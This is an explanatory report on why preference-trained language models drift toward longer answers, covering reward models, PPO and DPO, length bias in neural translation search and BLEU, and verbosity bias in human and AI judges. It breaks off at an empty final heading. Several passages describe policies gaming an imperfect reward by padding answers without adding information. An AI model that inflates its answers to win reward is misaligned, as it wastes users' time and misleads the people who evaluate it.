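# Why preference-trained language models drift toward longer answers, and what stops it

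## How preference training works and how answers lengthen

Preference training is a late stage in building language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Developers credit this stage with much of the helpfulness of modern chat assistants, but it also tends to make answers longer, often by more than the comparisons justify.

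When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI gave two causes. The first was in the human judgements, because the trainers who ranked the answers preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive". The second was in the procedure that turns those judgements into a new model. OpenAI called this over-optimisation, which means pushing a model so hard towards a high score that the score stops tracking what people like. The announcement has no figures for how much each cause contributed, but the diagnosis comes from the people who had the data.

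### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (2025) equates 4,000 tokens with about 2,600 words, so a token is roughly two thirds of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the text written so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and repeats. One of the tokens ends the answer when picked, so training that makes it less likely at each step makes answers longer.

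The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y with n tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink fast. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of about 0.11, and an answer of a hundred tokens about 0.0000000002. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so each term in the sum is negative, or zero if the model was certain of the token. When each token has a probability of 0.8, each term is about −0.22, and the total is about −2.2 for ten tokens and −22 for a hundred. Because no term is positive, adding a token never raises the total, however good the token is.

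### From comparisons to a score

Preference training starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has learned from example answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers, token by token, so the model learns to imitate them and its answers tend to be about as long.

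The next step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it and asked the trainers to rank them. Comparisons can also come from other sources. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length in preference training with three kinds of data: human judgements of long answers to open questions, pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and pairs that a model wrote under contrasting instructions, one of which was to be unhelpful. All three record which answer won but not why.

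To learn from such records, developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden score R, and that the gap between two scores determines how often the higher one wins. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the first should win with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

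A reward model is a language model adapted to produce this score. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the model until the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters pick one answer over another in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. The gap is the same whether raters picked the winner because it was more accurate or because it looked more thorough, so any preference for longer answers affects the score in the same way as a preference for correct ones.

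### From the score to a new model

The last step is reinforcement learning, which changes a model according to the rewards its own outputs receive. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, such as the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used for ChatGPT, then makes the answer's tokens more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The cycle repeats over many thousands of answers.

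Left alone, this process can drive the policy into strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and its scores are unreliable elsewhere. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. For a single answer the quantity to maximise is:

R(x, y) − λ × [log p_policy(y | x) − log p_reference(y | x)]

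The bracket measures how much more likely the policy makes the answer than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL penalty. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their main experiments. At that value, an answer that the policy makes about 148 times as likely as the reference model does (a difference of 5 in the logarithm) loses 0.2 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer more than 0.2 points higher than the alternative.

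This objective has no explicit term for length, but the reward model gives one score to the whole answer. If that score tends to rise with length, the policy can increase its reward by writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues cite six papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported outputs growing longer during this kind of training, and say that researchers had largely dismissed the growth as a quirk of PPO. In their own experiment with human judgements, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

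PPO can't be the whole explanation, because answers also lengthen under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's answers were on average twice as long as the answers in data with only a small bias towards length.

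### Useful content, padding and reasoning

An answer can get longer for different reasons. It may include more of what the user needs, such as a step that a shorter answer left out. It may include padding, such as a restated question, a generic caveat, a closing summary, or facts nobody asked for. Or the model may work through the problem at length before it answers, as reasoning models do. This report is mainly about padding.

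Reasoning is the easier of the other two to separate, since many systems mark it off from the answer. It can also add far more tokens. In data from the research group Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an average of 591 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and got 66% right. With its reasoning mode on, it used an average of 13,013 tokens, and its accuracy rose to 77%.

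Extra length seems to improve accuracy much less when it doesn't include reasoning. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) compared small models that answer questions about images. A model that wrote two to three times as much as the company's own concise model, but did not reason step by step, was less accurate in all eight groups of tasks. A model that did reason at length was clearly more accurate than the concise one in four of the eight groups at the smaller of two model sizes, and in one at the larger. The models also differed in their training data, so length alone can't account for the gaps, and DatologyAI sells the kind of data curation that came out ahead. Still, the comparison suggests that longer answers with step-by-step reasoning should be considered separately from those without it.

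Telling padding from useful content is harder, because padding is usually true and on topic. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, asked several models for the largest planet in the solar system. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added correct details, such as its diameter, its mass or how many Earths would fit inside it. A child writing a school report might be glad of these details, while someone filling in a crossword has to read past them. Whether a sentence is padding therefore depends on the user, and the model often has no information about who that is.

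Borisov and colleagues got round this by choosing prompts where almost everyone would agree that a short answer is enough. Their test, YapBench, has 304 of them: factual questions with a single answer, requests for one line of code, and messages too vague to answer, such as a bare "help". For each prompt they wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear, and then counted how many characters each of 76 models added to it, leaving out separately reported reasoning. The typical excess varied by an order of magnitude between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out as the briefest, with about 23 extra characters, against 87 for GPT-5.2, which also made the top ten. On vague messages many models wrote at length instead of asking what the user meant. (OpenAI had listed a similar fault in 2022: its models usually guessed at an ambiguous question when they should have asked.)

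Subtracting the length of the shortest sufficient answer works because that length is known in advance. There is no agreed shortest answer to a request to explain a medical diagnosis or compare two pension plans. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) uses a rougher measure, comparing the length of models' answers with that of the reference answers in existing datasets. It finds that answers from the GPT-3 family are mostly one to three times the reference length, those from GPT-4 and Llama 2 mostly three to ten times, and those from Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 often more than ten times. Some of the excess is surely padding, but some may be explanation that the reference answers lacked.

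Longer answers can contain both more correct information and more errors, even when a researcher can check every claim. In DatologyAI's tests of image descriptions, the long-winded reasoning model at the smaller size beat the concise one by 13 percentage points on how many of the objects in a picture the description mentions, but lost by 10 points on whether the description's claims have support. Each extra sentence can name another object correctly or add a mistake. So a reward model that favours longer answers isn't simply mistaken. Singhal and colleagues also concede that length may be a legitimate thing to reward where it goes with informativeness. It becomes a problem when the policy earns the reward for length without supplying the information.

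### How fast outputs have grown

Epoch AI's *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time* (2025) provides the best-known estimate of the overall trend. According to DatologyAI, which cites its figures, average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without a reasoning mode and about 5-fold a year for reasoning models, which by then produced about eight times as many tokens as the others.

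The questions behind these numbers came from mathematics and science tests, where even a model without a reasoning mode may write out its working, so longer outputs are not necessarily padded. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 216 tokens on GPQA Diamond and got 31% right, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 797 tokens and got 67% right. The 5-fold figure is also based on a short period, since nearly all the reasoning models in the data date from September 2024 to April 2025.

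Preference training is only one of several causes of this growth, and for reasoning models it is probably not the main one. Developers found that longer reasoning raises scores, but Toby Ord, working from the same data, notes that steady gains on hard mathematics problems take exponentially more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance has fallen, but that larger models and more reasoning have offset this fall, and in some cases more than offset it.

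Newer evidence on the trend is patchy and mixed. Across the 57 YapBench models with known release dates, later models padded their answers slightly more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation). The number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score, however, has dropped. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog's retelling of another Epoch analysis, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems, and that GPT-5.2 on its low-effort setting matched that score in December with 5 million.

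By late 2026 some researchers were complaining that models' prose was too dense. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that frontier models overuse constructions known to slow readers down. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, reports that they blame training that rewards correctness and efficiency over being understood. This suggests that developers can push a model's style towards compression as well as length, depending on what they reward. It doesn't show that padding has gone away, because dense prose can still run long.

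## Why translation systems produced short outputs and how they were corrected

Years before chat assistants became known for long answers, machine translation systems had the opposite problem. From about 2014, researchers reported that neural systems produced translations that were too short, and in one later test a system returned nothing for more than a third of the sentences. Like a chat model, a translation system scores an output by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. But a translation system traditionally then searches for the output with the highest total, and the length problem became apparent in that search.

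### Beam search

No computer can check every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). The shortcut that needs the least computation is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step and never revisits earlier choices. It can miss the most probable translation, because a token that ranks second now may lead to a much more probable continuation.

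Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several candidates at once. The number it keeps is the beam size, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty output and a score of 0.
2. Extend each unfinished output with every token in the vocabulary in turn, adding the log-probability of the new token to the score so far.
3. Keep the highest-scoring outputs, up to the beam size, and delete the others. Outputs that already end with the end symbol stay in the competition at their final score.
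4. Repeat from step 2 until the output in first place is a finished one.

Suppose the beam size is 2, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "A" 0.2 and the end symbol 0.01. The logarithms are about −0.7, −1.6 and −4.6. Beam search keeps "The" and "A" and drops the end symbol, which on its own is the empty translation. Ten tokens later, the better remaining candidate may have a total log probability of −6. The empty translation's −4.6 is higher, but beam search has already dropped it. A beam wide enough to keep the empty translation at the first step could well have returned it as the output.

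Each added token lowers an output's total log-probability, so the highest totals often belong to short outputs, and a wider beam is better at finding them, as Neubig (2017) notes in the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*. Researchers found that widening the beam often made translations worse, though in principle it should improve them. Murray and Chiang (2018) call this the beam problem. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, they argue that it is essentially the same as the brevity problem, their name for the shortness of the outputs.

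### How the end symbol caps the budget

A model could compensate for the falling total probability of a longer translation by giving the end symbol an extremely low probability until the translation is complete. Murray and Chiang explain why this is hard to get right. Their argument starts from label bias, a flaw that researchers first described in older models for labelling sequences item by item. The probabilities of all the continuations of a given beginning must add up to 1, so a model that has given a beginning too much probability can't reduce it later.

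Their example is a word-by-word translator that has read the French *un* but not yet the noun *hélicoptère*, so it can't tell whether to write "a" or "an". Perhaps it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. When the noun arrives, the 0.6 is divided among "a helicopter", "a chopper" and "a whirlybird", which leaves 0.2 for each if the split is even. "An" has only one continuation, "autogyro", which gets the whole 0.4. The most probable output is therefore "an autogyro", even though "a" was the more probable first word.

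The end symbol is the extreme case because nothing can follow it, so a translation that stops avoids the probability it would lose with each further token. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 in 24,000. A longer translation outscores it only if its own total stays above −10.1 to the end. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the total would fall below that after 45 tokens. The correct translation fell below it by the third step. Greedy search still returned a proper sentence, because the empty translation ranked only 622nd among the candidates for the first step.

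So before writing a word, the model has to estimate roughly how probable the whole translation will be, and set the probability of stopping below that. Ordinary training doesn't directly require this. *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* (Sountsov and Sarawagi, 2016) explained why. Sountsov and Sarawagi had encountered the problem at Google, in a system that suggested chat replies. Its suggestions were systematically short even after training on billions of examples.

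Take a correct reply of ten tokens and a wrong reply of one. To rank the correct reply first, the model needs a positive global margin, meaning that the long reply's total log-probability exceeds the short one's. Training, however, works token by token. The two replies compete directly only at the first position, where they differ, and the gap in log-probability there is the local margin. After that the long reply collects nine more terms, all negative:

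global margin = local margin + (sum of the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens)

Once the local margin is positive, raising it further reduces the training loss only a little, and regularisation limits the increase by penalising large parameter values. The remaining terms can't all go to zero, because many inputs have several good replies. "How are you?" might lead to "I am good", "I am great" or "I am fine, how about you?", and after "I am" the model must split its probability among them. The sum of these terms grows more negative with length, and no part of the training loss requires the local margin to be large enough to offset it.

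Sountsov and Sarawagi tested this on artificial data in which one long sequence made up 54% of cases and a one-token sequence 40%, so a model should rank the long one first whatever its length. With moderate regularisation, the standard model failed to do so once the long sequence had more than two tokens. They then trained models on Reddit comments and film subtitles. In 27% of the wrong predictions for Reddit and 21% for subtitles, the correct reply scored higher than the prediction at the point where the two diverged but lower in total. More than 98% of all wrong predictions scored higher than the correct reply, so a more thorough search would hardly have helped. For Reddit replies of more than four tokens, any beam wider than one lowered accuracy.

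One remedy was to score each reply as a single unit, which avoids the token-by-token sum. This method did better on long replies, but it can only choose from a fixed list of replies.

Sountsov and Sarawagi deny that the fault is label bias, and Eikema and Aziz (2020) agree in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* Label bias in the strict sense affects models that must choose outputs before processing the whole input, as the helicopter translator does. A neural translation model processes the entire source sentence first, and a product of token probabilities can represent any distribution over outputs. Murray and Chiang accept that the model has the whole input, but argue that it can still overestimate the probability of the end symbol and that later tokens can't correct the mistake. Both accounts attribute the error to estimates learned from limited data, so the disagreement is partly about whether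 to call it label bias.

### What wider and exact searches revealed

Murray and Chiang measured the drop in quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a system's output overlaps with human translations. With a beam of 10, their Russian–English system scored 24.9 and its translations were 90% as long as the human ones. With a beam of 150, it scored 22.5 and its translations were 81% as long. With a beam of 1,000, the score fell to 3.7 and the length to 31%, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. On sentences of ten words or fewer, the same increase in beam size lowered the score by less than two points, which is consistent with the idea of a budget that long sentences exceed.

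The researchers expected weaker models, trained on less data, to lose more from wider beams, but their results don't show a steady trend. When the beam widened from 10 to 150, the Russian–English system lost 2.4 points when trained on all its data, 3.6 on half and 1.9 on a tenth.

Even a beam of 1,000 doesn't guarantee finding the highest-scoring output. Stahlberg and Byrne developed a search that does. It works because each added token lowers a translation's total score, the same property that leads to short outputs. Once a partial translation scores below a complete one, no continuation of it can score higher, so the search can discard it. The search takes the beam search result as the first score to exceed, then follows one branch at a time to its end, trying the end symbol first at every step. This is too slow for everyday translation, but it found the highest-scoring output for all 2,169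 sentences of an English–German test set.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the highest score | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. The translations people used were good because beam search had failed to find the highest-scoring output. These search errors had hidden an error in the model, and each improvement in the search exposed more of it.

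A better model reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The strongest system that Stahlberg and Byrne tested still scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of the sentences. With their main model, the empty translation scored highest for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. Forbidding outputs shorter than a quarter of the source didn't fix the problem either, because the bias favors short outputs in general, and many of the translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum.

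### Whether the most probable output is the right target

All these results concern the single highest-scoring output. Eikema and Aziz argue that translation systems should never have been searching for it, because the most probable output can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads. That sequence is still extremely unlikely to occur, because almost all the probability belongs to the vast number of sequences with around 60 heads. In the same way, a translation model may spread its probability over thousands of reasonable translations, each slightly less probable than the empty translation.

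To look at the whole distribution, Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random outputs for each source sentence according to the model's probabilities, in six translation directions between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text like the training data, these samples matched the lengths of human translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. Empty outputs were rare. Depending on the languages and the text, between 3% and 33% of source sentences had any, and those that did had about one in 1,000 samples. For many sentences, all 1,000 samples were different, so no single translation stood out.

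Eikema and Aziz instead propose minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the system draws a set of samples, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation resembles nothing else in the set, so it isn't chosen, even without any correction for length. With 30 samples and METEOR, another automatic measure of overlap, this method averaged 28.8 on the test data against 28.6 for beam search. It did better for the languages with little training data and clearly worse for German (34.4 against 37.1), where they suspect it needed more samples.

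Their reply changes the diagnosis, but the model is still partly at fault. A human translator who handed in a blank page for one sentence in a thousand would be making a mistake. The model gives empty translations slightly too much probability, and searching for the most probable output turns that small error into a complete failure. Chat assistants usually pick each token partly at random instead of searching for the answer with the highest total log-probability, which helps explain why these totals don't make their answers short.

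### Dividing by length and paying per word

Developers of translation systems mostly kept beam search and changed the score. Murray and Chiang list three corrections in common use. With s for the summed log-probability and m for the number of tokens, the corrected scores are:

- Length normalisation: s / m
- Google's correction, from its 2016 translation system: s / [(5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α]
- Word reward: s + γ × m

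Length normalisation ranks outputs by their average log-probability per token. Google's version divides the total log-probability by (5 + length)^α / (5 + 1)^α, where α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the divisor is 1 and the ranking doesn't change. The added fives soften the effect on short outputs. Translation software often labels this divisor a "length penalty", although it favours longer outputs. The word reward adds a constant γ to the score for every token.

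Take a 2-token output with a total of −3 and a 10-token output with a total of −5:

| Score | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −3.00 | −5.00 | Short |
| Length normalisation | −1.50 | −0.50 | Long |
| Google's correction, α = 0.6 | −2.73 | −2.89 | Short |
| Google's correction, α = 1 | −2.57 | −2.00 | Long |
| Word reward, γ = 0.3 | −2.40 | −2.00 | Long |

The long output scores higher once α passes about 0.67 under Google's correction, or once γ passes 0.25 under the word reward. An extra token raises the score under a word reward if its probability is above e^−γ (74% for γ = 0.3), and under length normalisation if it is more probable than the average so far. A run of highly predictable tokens can therefore improve the score under either method while adding little to the translation.

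Murray and Chiang prefer the word reward, partly because they can learn γ from data. They leave the translation model as it is and define a loss that falls as the human translation's corrected score rises relative to those of all other translations. The slope of this loss with respect to γ is the expected length of the output minus the length of the human translation. Computing the expectation exactly would mean going through every possible translation, so they substitute the length of the system's top-ranked output ŷ. With y* for the human translation and η for the step size, the update is:

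γ ← γ + η × (|y*| − |ŷ|)

Tuning raises γ when the output is too short and lowers it when the output is too long. This is the update rule of the perceptron, one of the earliest learning algorithms. About 1,000 sentences are enough for tuning, which took from a few minutes to several hours in most tests. The same method fails for Google's correction, where it drives α towards infinity.

Both the word reward and plain division worked well. The Russian–English system that had scored 3.7 with a beam of 1,000 scored 25.7 with the word reward and 25.3 with division. Even with a beam of 10, the score rose from 24.9 to 26.5 with the word reward and 26.2 with division, and the outputs were 96% to 102% as long as the human translations. Neither correction was clearly better across languages.

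The word reward has to be tuned for each system and beam size. The learned value of γ ranged from 0.35 for one English–French setting to 1.20 for a French–English one, although the two systems had the same design and the same data. It also changed with the beam size. When Murray and Chiang tried values from 0 to 1.2 on two systems, BLEU varied by more than 4.5 points. Neubig describes an alternative that depends on the length of the source sentence. It uses the training data to estimate how likely each output length is for a source sentence of that length, then multiplies the model's probability by that estimate.

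Stahlberg and Byrne tested how well length normalisation corrects the problem by running exact search on length-normalised scores. The search finished in reasonable time for about half of the test set. On these sentences, exact search without normalisation scored 27.2, and its outputs were too short, with a length ratio of 0.74. With normalisation it scored 36.4, with a ratio of 1.03. Beam search with a beam of 10 and no normalisation still did slightly better, at 37.0. If the normalised score were a good measure of quality, finding its maximum should have beaten an approximate search on the unnormalised score. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation steers the search towards roughly the right length but doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model.

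In another experiment, they forced exact search to produce outputs of the same length as the human translation, and it scored 37.9, the best result on these sentences. The model's scores were therefore useful for comparing translations of equal length and misleading mainly when the lengths differed. Both kinds of correction later reappeared in preference training, where developers use an averaged log-probability as a training reward and apply a per-token penalty to long answers.

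### BLEU's brevity penalty

BLEU was designed from the start to deal with short outputs, because a system could otherwise have scored well by producing very little text. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the measure in *BLEU* in 2002 and based it on precision, which is the share of the output's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in human reference translations. Simple precision is easy to inflate. The output "the the the the the the the" gets full marks if a reference contains "the". BLEU therefore credits a word only as many times as it occurs in any single reference, so this output scores 2/7 if the reference contains "the" twice.

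That limit stops repetition but not brevity. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the output "of the" for a sentence whose references have 16 to 18 words. Both words and the pair occur in a reference, so the output has perfect precision for single words and for pairs. Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. They rejected recall because BLEU compares an output with several references at once. An output such as "I always invariably perpetually do" covers more of the references' combined vocabulary than "I always do", but is a worse translation.

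Instead they multiply the precision by a brevity penalty. With c for the total length of the system's output and r for the total length of the references (taking the closest reference for each sentence), the penalty is:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Under BLEU's brevity penalty, an output at 90% of the reference length keeps about 89% of its score, and one at half the length keeps 37%. A system that always wrote 2 words where the reference has 16 would keep less than a thousandth. Overlong outputs get no separate penalty because their extra words already lower the precision. Papineni and colleagues compute the penalty over the whole test set, so one short sentence barely lowers the score if the others make up for it.

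The formula gives a brevity penalty of about 0.11 for the Russian–English system with a beam of 1,000, whose output was 31% of the reference length. Dividing the BLEU score of 3.7 by this penalty gives a precision of roughly 34, compared with roughly 28 for a beam of 10. The few words that the wide beam produced therefore matched the human translations better than the fuller output did. Without the penalty, the wide beam would have had the higher BLEU score, even though more than a third of its outputs were blank.

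### Pairwise tuning and its own length failures

A safeguard that works when a metric is used to evaluate a system may fail when developers train on that metric. Translation researchers found this with phrase-based systems, which preceded neural ones. These systems combine scores from components such as a table of phrase translations, a model of fluent English and a constant per word. A separate step, called tuning, sets the weight of each component so that the output scores well on BLEU.

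In 2011 Hopkins and May introduced pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), a tuning method and early relative of preference training. The translation system uses its current weights to produce many candidate translations of each sentence in a set. For each sentence, PRO draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates, drops those with close quality scores, and keeps the 50 with the largest difference. It then adjusts the weights so that the better candidate in each pair ranks higher, and the cycle repeats. PRO differs from preference training mainly in that it judges candidates by an automatic score and adjusts the weights of the system's components instead of a whole neural network.

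*Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) reports three Arabic–English experiments in which systems tuned with PRO produced outputs at 95% to 98% of the reference length on the tuning data. The paper traces much of the shortfall to BLEU+1, a variant of BLEU used to score single sentences. Ordinary BLEU gives a sentence zero whenever none of its four-word sequences matches the reference. BLEU+1 avoids this by adding one to both the number of matches and the number of sequences. When nothing matches, a four-word output, which contains one such sequence, therefore gets a precision of 1/2, while a ten-word output, which contains seven, gets 1/8. This inflates precision most for short outputs but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged.

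Adding one to the reference length as well restored much of the balance. In the experiment with the shortest outputs, the length ratio rose from 0.952 to 0.991, and BLEU on new text rose by 0.65 points. When Nakov and colleagues went further and turned the brevity penalty into a bonus for outputs longer than the reference, two of the three systems produced outputs that were too long, and their BLEU scores fell.

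They also swapped the scores that different tuning methods optimise, to check whether the method was causing the problem. PRO produced outputs of exactly the right length on the tuning data when it optimised a version of BLEU computed over many sentences. Another method, MIRA, which normally had no length problem, produced short translations when it optimised BLEU+1. The objective was therefore the main cause, although PRO's outputs were still somewhat shorter than MIRA's under the same score. Researchers who attributed longer chatbot answers to PPO could have used a similar test.

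PRO had another length failure, which started with outputs that were too long. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) tuned a system on only the longer half of their sentences and lost about three BLEU points. In the first round, the better candidates happened to be slightly longer than the worse ones, averaging 45.2 words against 44.6, and PRO shifted the weights too far towards longer outputs. The overlong outputs then entered the candidate pool as bad examples, and PRO kept selecting them because it keeps the pairs with the largest difference in quality. By the third round, the worse candidates averaged 261 words, against 46 for the better ones. Many were near-gibberish, which Nakov and colleagues call monsters, and comparisons with them gave the system almost no information about how to tell a good translation from a fair one.

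The pool carried over from round to round, so the process couldn't recover. Correcting BLEU+1 helped only a little, because this fault was in how PRO selected its pairs. The best fix was to reject any pair whose lengths differed by more than five words. That raised BLEU from 44.7 to 48.1 and made repeated runs far more consistent. Accepting pairs at random also got rid of the monsters, but it slightly lowered the score on the full tuning set, where the monsters had done no visible harm.

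Even when tuning works properly, the length of a system's output depends on the examples it was tuned on. In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) tuned systems on sets of short, medium and long sentences from Arabic and Spanish. They measured verbosity as the number of English words per source word. With the older standard method, minimum error rate training, the verbosity of the output correlated almost perfectly with that of the human translations (r = 0.98). With PRO the correlation was weaker (r = 0.44), and the length of the source sentences also had an effect. Systems tuned on short sentences produced slightly shorter translations than the human ones, and those tuned on long sentences produced longer ones. Guzmán and colleagues note that verbosity is often a translator's stylistic choice and is not necessarily connected to quality.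 If the people who wrote the examples preferred wordier English, the system's output could therefore become wordier too.

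## Why human raters, AI judges and leaderboards favour longer answers

Raters pick the longer of two answers more often than not. Preference training relies on them because most requests to a chat assistant have no reference answer to compare lengths with, whereas a translation researcher can use a human translation. The rater may be a paid worker, a member of the public or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to compare the answers. AI judges are popular because they are cheap. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about 5 cents for each GPT-4 judgement and cite a cost of about 75 cents for a human one.

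Longer answers may win because they contain more of what people asked for, or because raters use length as a shortcut, since it takes less effort to see that an answer looks thorough than to check it. Asking people which reason applies to them doesn't help much. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of chatbots for health questions, participants who got longer answers more often reported scanning them, while those who got shorter ones more often read the whole text. Yet when asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

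A better test changes an answer's length but keeps its content. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded answers made up of lists by repeating some of the items. Saito and colleagues report that the padding fooled GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. Few real answers are padded so crudely, so GPT-4 may still favour longer answers in practice.

### GPT-4 against human raters

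Saito and colleagues studied more natural differences in length by having a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as a draw unless the two verdicts agreed. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large enough. But the longer blog posts may simply have been better.

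They therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant. People favoured the longer replies here too. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them when they had chosen the longer side, and agreed much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The measure of verbosity bias is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

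verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | human chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | human chose the longer)

A positive value means that the judge favours longer answers more than the human raters do. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters 33 percentage points more often when they had preferred the shorter answer than when they had preferred the longer one.

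This measure compares the AI judge with human choices, not with correct answers, which makes sense if the judge's job is to replace human raters. But a second human rater might not score zero either. Suppose each rater independently had a 60% chance of picking the longer reply, whatever the replies said. One rater would then disagree with another 60% of the time when the other had picked the shorter reply and 40% of the time when the other had picked the longer one, which gives a verbosity bias of 0.2. HH-RLHF has only one human label per pair, so Saito and colleagues had no human score to compare with GPT-4's. Part of GPT-4's 0.328 may reflect a preference for length that it shares with people.

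### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judges' preferences mainly because longer answers contain more information. They model an answer's perceived quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds to the instruction, so repeating a passage doesn't increase it.

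In a test of this idea, GPT-4 answered the same questions under different instructions, and then compared each version with its ordinary answer. A version of equal quality should win 50% of the time. Instructions that asked for contradictions, flawed logic, or broad and unrelated detail lowered desirability but left information mass about the same, and the resulting answers won well under half of their comparisons. Pasting the ordinary answer three times tripled its length, but that version also won well under half.

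Other instructions changed how much information the answers contained. Concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones 66%. When Hu and colleagues asked for answers of set lengths, the win rate rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913. If GPT-4 had rewarded length alone, the pasted answers would have won and the win rate wouldn't have fallen for the longest answers.

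The preference can still be harmful. Entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not how much of it the reader wanted, and Jupiter's diameter counts as information even for someone who only needs the planet's name. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the question was whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 systematically chose long answers even when they were wrong.

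### Judges in 2026

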